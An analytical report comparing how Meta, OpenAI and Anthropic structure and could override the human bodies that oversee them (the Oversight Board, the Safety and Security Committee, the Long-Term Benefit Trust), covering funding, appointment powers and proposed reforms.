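It is less clear who could take Meta or the trustees to court. The trust agreement mentions an enforcer under Delaware's purpose trust statute, but its main text does not name one. The 2023 LLC agreement gave enforceable rights to the LLC, its owner, its managers, the trustees and two senior administrators, but not to ordinary board members or Facebook users. The board's co-chairs have since become managers, so they may be able to sue under the revised agreement if it has a similar clause.

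### How the documents changed from 2019 to 2025

Meta had the most control at the beginning. The trust agreement dates from October 16, 2019, and the Oversight Board's *Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2019) took effect the next day. At first, a Delaware trust company, part of the bank Brown Brothers Harriman, served as both the corporate trustee and the only individual trustee. Until separate individual trustees took office, Meta could dictate the terms of board members' contracts, but the board could not start deciding cases.

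The table shows the main later changes. The Trust's current agreement combines the June and December 2025 amendments, so some of the changes listed under June may date from December.

| Date | Change | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | The Trust can support oversight of other companies' platforms | The Trust |
| June 2025 | The corporate trustee loses its veto over most amendments | Individual trustees |
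| June 2025 | The co-chairs become managers of the LLC | The board |
| June 2025 | Meta loses its automatic right to the LLC's monthly accounts | The board and trustees |
| June 2025 | The individual trustees gain a vote on a yearly investment plan | Individual trustees |
| December 2025 | Meta apparently gains more time in which to make a trustee resign | Meta |

Before June 2025, the corporate trustee had one vote on changes to the LLC agreement, and the individual trustees together had the other. Every amendment to the trust agreement also needed the corporate trustee's approval. Meta had chosen the corporate trustee, so it was never an ideal check on the company. Still, it could have refused a change that both Meta and the individual trustees wanted, such as the December amendment.

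The co-chairs' new position gives the board a say in its own administration. In 2023, the head of the board's staff had to consult the co-chairs about senior appointments, but they could not approve or reject anyone. As managers, they now help set the annual budget and operating strategy, and help appoint or dismiss the executive director. The trustees can still outvote them on these decisions.

Meta can still block changes to how the Trust invests its money. In 2023, the Trust had to keep its money in one government money market fund unless Meta agreed otherwise. Now the corporate trustee proposes a plan each year, and both Meta and the individual trustees must approve it. If either refuses, the previous plan continues. The June changes moved power from the corporate trustee to the individual trustees and the co-chairs but left nearly all of Meta's vetoes in place.

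### The wider purpose and other platforms

The Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) rewrote the Trust's purpose to cover decisions about content on "one or more online platforms", including Facebook and Instagram. It also allowed the Trust to fund other bodies that might arise under new laws. The Trust later financed Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and several social media companies under European Union law.

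The wider purpose could make the board less dependent on Meta if another company joined. Any American person or company can contribute to the Trust if the corporate trustee accepts the money. A foreign company would presumably have to contribute through an American subsidiary. Contributors that run platforms also commit to following the board's decisions on individual posts.

A new contributor to the Oversight Board's budget would not share Meta's powers, because the trust agreement defines the settlor as Meta alone. If another social network contributed half of the budget, Meta would still appoint every trustee and could veto any amendment to the trust agreement or the Oversight Board Charter. The other company would be accepting rulings from a board whose trustees depended on its competitor. Meta could share or give up some of its powers, but the other company could not require this under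 the existing documents.

### Why an irrevocable trust still needs new money

Meta committed $130 million to the Trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and later added more. In May 2026 it committed to funding the board through 2028 but did not disclose the amount.

Because these gifts are irrevocable, Meta cannot punish the board for an unwelcome decision by withdrawing money already in the Trust. But the board spends that money every year, and the trust agreement does not oblige anyone to replace it, except that Meta must contribute if the Trust cannot afford the insurance premiums for the LLC's managers. In the 2023 version, this duty applied only while one institution held both trustee positions, so by then it had no practical effect.

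Meta promises in the bylaws to fund the Trust "upfront for at least six (6) years". If that period began in 2019, it has already ended. Meta can also amend the promise with the trustees' consent, because it is in Article 2. The board can veto such amendments to protect its authority, but Meta could argue that funding is not part of that authority.

The trustees can send Meta a financial report and recommend that it contribute more, but the company may follow or ignore this advice "in its sole and absolute discretion". Meta also receives the Trust's accounts early each month, so it knows roughly how long the money will last.

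Suppose the Trust had $80 million left and the board cost $40 million a year. Meta could end the board's work within about two years by adding no more money to the Trust, without having to dismiss anyone, amend a document or give a reason. The effects would begin sooner, because staff would look for other jobs and the managers might cut the number of cases to make the money last.

A large enough endowment would prevent this. If the Trust's investments returned 4% a year after inflation, it would need $1 billion to cover the same $40 million budget indefinitely. The $280 million that Meta contributed in 2019 and 2022 would have produced only about $11 million a year, so the Trust has to spend its capital and ask for more.

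The value of the 2026 commitment depends partly on how Meta makes the payments. Meta cannot take back money once it reaches the Trust. But if Meta has only promised to pay in installments, the trust agreement would not require it to make the later payments, and the trustees would need a separate contract to enforce them.

### Testing the board's powers: January 2025

In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States. These were among the most important changes to its content policies since the board began work. Meta could make them without amending any of the four governing documents, so neither the trustees nor the board could veto them.

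The board could not have reversed the changes afterward, either. It decides cases under Meta's own content policies and values, so when Meta changes a policy, it changes part of the standard the board applies. Meta can ask the board for an advisory opinion before changing a policy, but it does not have to, and the opinion is not binding.

The board's strongest power was over individual posts. Suppose a user reported a post that the old rules prohibited and the new rules allowed, and Meta left it up. After exhausting Meta's appeals process, the user could ask the board for a review. If the board took the case and ordered the post removed, Meta would have to remove it within seven days, unless doing so could violate the law. Meta would also have to look for identical posts in a similar context, but it would remove them only if it decided that it had the technical and operational capacity. Posts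 that made the same point in different words could stay up.

The board had even less power over fact-checking. Ending the program was not a decision about a particular post, so nobody could appeal it. The June 2025 bylaws list appeals against fact-checkers' "false" ratings only as something Meta may allow in the future. Such appeals would not have required Meta to keep employing fact-checkers.

The board could still criticize Meta and force it to answer in public, since Meta must respond to its recommendations within 60 days. In April 2025 the board criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily and urged it to assess their effects on human rights. Such criticism can embarrass Meta and give regulators or journalists useful information, but Meta can keep the policy if it is willing to tolerate the criticism.

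The board would need an amendment to the Oversight Board Charter to gain a veto over future policy changes. Meta could block the amendment even if a majority of the board's members and a majority of the trustees supported it. The board's formal powers have never included control of Meta's content policies, so Meta does not need to weaken those powers to keep that control.

### The 2026 talks and a possible role in AI

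In 2026, talks about the board's future included a possible role in AI governance. Its long-term future is still not secure, because Meta has not publicly promised any money beyond 2028 and, according to Platformer, may stop paying then.

Under its present rules, the board can review eligible posts that people make with AI. But the bylaws exclude content on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram's private messages, so the board could not review a harmful answer that a chatbot gave a user there. Meta could change this exclusion.

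Giving the board power to review models before release would be a much larger change. The Trust's purpose is content governance on online platforms, which does not naturally include testing whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon. The trustees and Meta would probably have to amend the trust agreement. Meta and majorities of both the trustees and the board would then have to amend the Oversight Board Charter. Meta would also have to accept new duties under Article 2 of the bylaws, such as giving the board access to test results and obeying an order to delay a release.

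Meta would thus have to consent at every stage, and the board would be negotiating with the company it relies on for its budget after 2028. The board might gain bargaining power if another AI company contributed money and asked it to review that company's products. But unless Meta first gave up some of its rights, the other company would be submitting to overseers whose trustees Meta, a competitor, could appoint and replace.

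## The three structures compared: what it would take to replace the overseers

Ordinary investors cannot vote out the overseers at any of the three companies. But at each one, a smaller group can replace at least some of the overseers or take away their powers.

| Question | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the overseers? | The trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Apparently the Foundation's own directors, including Sam Altman | Members: the board, if the trustees approve. Trustees: Meta |
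| Who can remove them? | The trustees, when a one-year term ends; the rules for mid-term removal are not public | Apparently a majority of the directors, without cause | Members: the trustees, for breaking the code of conduct. Trustees: Meta at set times, or most of the other trustees, without cause |
| Who can rewrite the rules? | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The Foundation's board, after notifying two states of the main changes | The trustees with Meta's consent; some changes also need the board's |
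| Who can enforce them? | Anthropic, and large stockholders of long standing | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Unclear; possibly the trustees and the managers of the board's LLC |

### One costly decision at each company

Suppose each body makes a decision that costs its company billions of dollars, and the company's leaders want the overseers removed within a year. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the Trust vote to hold back a new model for six months. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halts a release for six months. At Meta, the Oversight Board, which has no power over models, orders the company to restore a post that infuriates the government of a large country, and advertisers there leave.

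| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest override path | Founders and employees overrule the Trust | The Foundation's board replaces three of the SSC's five members | Meta replaces four trustees, who then stop renewing board members' terms |
| Who must agree | Four of the seven founders, and an unknown share of the employees' votes | Six of the Foundation's eleven directors | Mark Zuckerberg, then the new trustees |
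| Likely time | One to three months | About two days | Up to 18 months for the trustees; about four and a half years for the whole board |
| Who would learn of it | The public, at the latest when directors changed | Perhaps nobody outside, until OpenAI announced it | The other trustees; the public might notice only the departures |
| Steps that rest on published texts | The founders' 50.1% vote | The limits on who can chair the SSC | Nearly all of them |
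| Steps that rest on unpublished texts | Any that use the trust agreement, still private in October 2026 | The vote itself, under the Foundation's current bylaws | The dates of the trustees' terms |

OpenAI's path is the quickest because nobody would have to leave the Foundation's board. Six of its eleven directors are not on the SSC, if OpenAI's last published list is still accurate: Bret Taylor, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince. If a simple majority decides, those six could outvote all five committee members. They could keep Zico Kolter as chair and Paul Christiano as a member, and fill the other three seats from among themselves. The three new members could then approve the release by three votes to two.

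This would satisfy the conditions in the California memorandum about directors who serve only the Foundation. The Foundation also might not have to warn the attorney general, because the committee's authority would stay the same. Under the 2016 bylaws, a special board meeting needed only 48 hours' notice. The attorney general could still sue directors who had put profit ahead of the mission, but might not hear about the change until the next meeting with the board.

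The plan would need Altman's own vote. If he abstained, the directors would split five to five and the committee would stay in place. He left the SSC in 2024, apparently over conflicts of interest, and he would have the same conflict here. A published rule barring the chief executive from voting on the SSC's membership would settle whether he could vote.

Anthropic's leaders would have to persuade many more people. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. That fits Mowshowitz's reading, since employees would then decide the outcome when the founders and the Trust disagreed. A listed company usually needs a month or more to prepare a formal vote. Anthropic would also have to report any director's removal to the US securities regulator within four business days,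 so the removal would be hard to keep private.

Stokel-Walker considers Anthropic's structure very hard to change because several groups must agree. That describes an outside investor's position well, but Anthropic can move fast when the right people agree. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company asked its stockholders to approve the founders' special shares. The new arrangement was in force when trading began on November 19, eight weeks after Business Standard's report.

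Management might first dispute the directors' right to decide. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate giving the board the decision on such releases. But Delaware law puts a company's board in charge of its business, so a clear resolution against the release would normally bind the chief executive.

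Meta's leaders would fail the one-year test. They could replace most or all of the trustees within a year if the trustees' terms happened to end at the right times, and the new trustees could demote the Oversight Board's co-chairs. But most of the members who made the decision would still be in office, because the bylaws forbid removing members over their content decisions. Meta also could not cut off the board's funding within a year, because it has promised money through 2028.

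All these paths assume that the overseers refuse to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to stay, but pressure from employees and investors led most of them to leave within five days.

### Why overseers might choose their own successors

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for companies abandoning their social commitments under market pressure. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies their theory to OpenAI and Anthropic.

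Suppose a bidder offers to buy a listed company for 20% more than its market price and plans to raise profits by cutting safety tests. An investor with $10,000 of stock would gain $2,000 by selling. The investor might give up the $2,000 to save the tests, but with 100,000 other stockholders, one person's refusal will almost certainly make no difference. So the investor sells, and the others sell for the same reason. The company's directors can foresee this, and they may cut the tests themselves to keep the share price high and the bidder away. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximize profit, so they could cut the tests even without a bidder.

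Hart and Zingales list several defenses for a founder who wants to prevent this, including shares with unequal votes and a board entrenched like a charitable foundation's. Unequal votes have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. But shares with extra votes protect a mission only while their holders believe in it.

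A self-selecting body does not depend on the founders in this way. Someone who bought every ordinary share of Anthropic would still have no say in who became a trustee. Anthropic's trustees also have no outside appointer to please, unlike Meta's.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against stockholders when the greater danger came from "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who own part of a company and also provide something it cannot do without. Both companies were private at the time and had no large, dispersed group of stockholders. A research team that dislikes a decision can do more damage than a stockholder who sells, because it can move to a competitor and halt the company's work. Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI.

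Paying people in stock also changes what they want from the company. Employees who earn only a salary have reason to prefer a cautious employer, because a reckless one might go bankrupt, but employees with stock can make a fortune if a risky plan succeeds. Investors buying employees' shares valued OpenAI at $29 billion and then, about a year later, at $80 billion, so by early 2024 a board that slowed the company down could have cost its staff a lot of money.

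The theory fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023 well. It also gives a reason to worry about Anthropic's newer rules, which came after the Harvard chapter. Amazon and Google now hold only non-voting stock, but Anthropic can't ignore them because it needs enormous amounts of computing power and they supply it. Anthropic's employees could already threaten to quit, and they may now also have a formal vote on the Trust's powers. The chapter may underestimate how many of them care more about the mission than about their stock, though nobody can be sure until the two conflict.

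### Who holds self-selected overseers to account

Fried and Reiter argue against self-selection from the investors' point of view. In the abstract of their paper, reproduced by LexBlog, they call the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic "self-appointed mission guardians" who decide how much of other people's profit to give up. They say only Ben & Jerry's had tried this arrangement before.

There is more evidence about companies that foundations own or control, which are common in many European countries. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research showing that these companies have been fairly profitable, so leaving control to a body with a mission need not ruin the investors. The comparison is imperfect because a foundation that owns most of a company loses money when it makes an expensive mistake, while Anthropic's trustees own none of the company and the OpenAI Foundation owns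 roughly a quarter.

The same research suggests two conditions for success. Foundation directors should keep some distance from the company's managers and think of themselves as the company's "virtual owners". OpenAI does badly on the first, since all nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for people in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic may do badly on the second, because trustees on one-year terms have little time to develop an owner's commitment.

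Lawsuits are unlikely to correct overseers who are too lenient. Anthropic's stockholders would have a good reason to sue trustees who wasted the company's money, but according to the Harvard chapter, they would presumably not sue trustees for allowing something profitable but unsafe.

The trustees' slowness in filling the board is a milder example of the same problem, since the people entitled to sue them had no financial reason to make them hurry. Under the charter as the chapter describes it, the Trust could elect three of Anthropic's five directors from May 24, 2027, or from eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic appears to have reached $6 billion by the end of June 2024. Unless a later amendment moved the milestone, the Trust therefore had the right to elect a majority by about the end of February 2025, roughly a year before its appointees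 made up a majority of the board.

### Appointment by the company or by an outside authority

A company that appoints its own overseers can choose people who understand the business and replace those who do the job badly. But it will also be tempted to replace effective overseers who oppose its plans.

How long the company keeps this power matters more than whether it made the first appointments. Frazier called Anthropic's reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Either effect should fade as the trustees choose successors, and by October 2026 only one of the original five was left. Meta's influence over its trustees doesn't fade, because every trustee, old or new, will face another period in which Meta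 can demand a resignation.

No outside authority chooses the overseers for any of the three bodies. California and Delaware came closest by setting conditions on which boards the SSC's chair may join, but they let OpenAI choose the person. If an outside authority appointed the overseers, they could be answerable to the public without depending on the company.

But governments have their own interests. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, so a federal official who chose its overseers would be acting for one of its customers. An elected state official might prefer overseers who wouldn't endanger local jobs. A scientific academy or a panel of retired judges would have fewer such conflicts, but voters couldn't remove its members for choosing bad overseers.

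### Whether an override protects against bad overseers

Self-selected overseers can be wrong for years with no one able to correct them. Suppose Anthropic's trustees became convinced, on poor evidence, that a model used in thousands of hospitals was dangerous, and elected directors who withdrew it. If the trustees kept reappointing one another, patients could suffer as well as investors.

Morley and colleagues defend the stockholders' power to act without the trustees' consent as a safeguard against this kind of failure. In the 2023 design, the same procedures governed changes to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. The trustees could also agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to a majority of the board, with the directors.

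In the Ben & Jerry's dispute, Unilever made a deal that bypassed the independent directors. This is another argument for an override, because a company that can overrule its overseers openly and lawfully has less reason to look for a hidden way to do it.

But whoever holds the override also decides what counts as a mistake. In 2023 the stockholders held it, and they lose money when a company is too cautious. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees hold it now. Both groups would notice an expensive delay long before they noticed that the trustees had become too permissive.

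An override would be fairer if it also required the consent of somebody with nothing to gain from either outcome. For instance, the founders and employees could vote to dismiss the trustees, but only if a judge first found that the trustees had abandoned the Trust's purpose. Getting that ruling might take a year or more, and the trustees could keep making the same mistake in the meantime. A temporary limit on new appointments would reduce the harm.

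### Proposed remedies and their costs

Publishing the remaining agreements would be the easiest reform. loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the contract language behind the SSC's approval right and the board resolution that defines the committee's powers. OpenAI Group must already publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, the first due around the end of October 2026. The campaign suggested using the report to answer several of these questions.

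Publication would make a quiet change much harder, but it wouldn't by itself block any way of replacing the overseers, because everyone would keep their vote. Because the Oversight Board publishes its trust agreement, outsiders can see that Meta apparently gained more time to make trustees resign. The drawbacks are small. Companies might need to black out some commercial terms, and people who wanted to overrule Anthropic's Trust would learn exactly how many votes they needed.

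Outside nominators would make more difference at OpenAI and Meta than at Anthropic. If an independent panel proposed three candidates for every vacancy on the SSC and the Foundation's board had to choose one, the six directors in the example could no longer appoint themselves, which would close the two-day path. Meta could arrange something similar by delegating its power to appoint trustees, though it would also have to give up its power to make them resign. At Anthropic, nominators would reduce management's informal influence over new trustees, but they could not stop founders and employees from overruling the Trust. Vacancies would also last longer, and the Trust has already had trouble filling them. Whoever chose the panel would have to be independent too.

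Longer, staggered terms would protect individual overseers from their colleagues and appointers. If Anthropic's five trustees served five-year terms, with one ending each year, a group that gained control of appointments would need between two and three years to replace a majority. A lone dissenter would also no longer face a vote every year. For this to work at OpenAI or Meta, the rules would have to forbid removal without cause during a term, because otherwise a majority could end the term at any time. But a lazy or foolish overseer who did nothing seriously wrong could then stay for years. Nonrenewable terms would at least ensure that such a person eventually left, and would remove the temptation to please whoever decides on renewals.

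More notice before amendments would help most against a sudden surrender of the OpenAI Foundation's control. The states now get 21 days to study a change and would benefit from six months. The notice requirement should also cover changes in the SSC's membership, since the quickest way to replace the overseers at OpenAI may not require any notice. At Anthropic, public notice before an override vote would give employees time to hear the trustees' side. But a fixed waiting period would also delay good changes, such as correcting a drafting error that prevented the SSC from halting a dangerous release. Changes that only strengthen the overseers should therefore take effect at once.

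A regulator's veto would be stronger than notice, because a state that objected would no longer have to persuade a judge. With a veto, the state could stop the Foundation from selling its Class N stock and, if the law covered all three companies, stop Anthropic's founders and employees from disabling the Trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat should not rely on companies' private arrangements, and a veto would be one way to act on that advice.

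A regulator could misuse the veto, for example to protect weak overseers it liked or to demand favors in return for its consent. Clear legal grounds for refusal and a right of appeal would limit this. But even an honest regulator could only block changes, not make timid overseers use their powers.

None of these reforms would prevent employees from threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The Harvard chapter therefore considers giving employees more stock if their company meets its safety goals and less if it has serious accidents, with a body like Anthropic's Trust judging the results. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, and that stock awarded after three years will not deter someone from work whose harm appears only after ten years.

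Companies could also pay employees and suppliers more in cash and less in stock, and borrow the money by selling unusual bonds. One kind would not need repaying if the company met its social goals. Another would pay low interest but turn into stock if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce everyone else's share of the company. Employees and investors would then lose money by pushing the overseers aside. According to the chapter, private companies probably could not find enough lenders willing to accept such terms. Anthropic has a better chance because it can now offer bonds to the public, but its computing bills are so large that it would probably still have to raise most of its money in ordinary ways.
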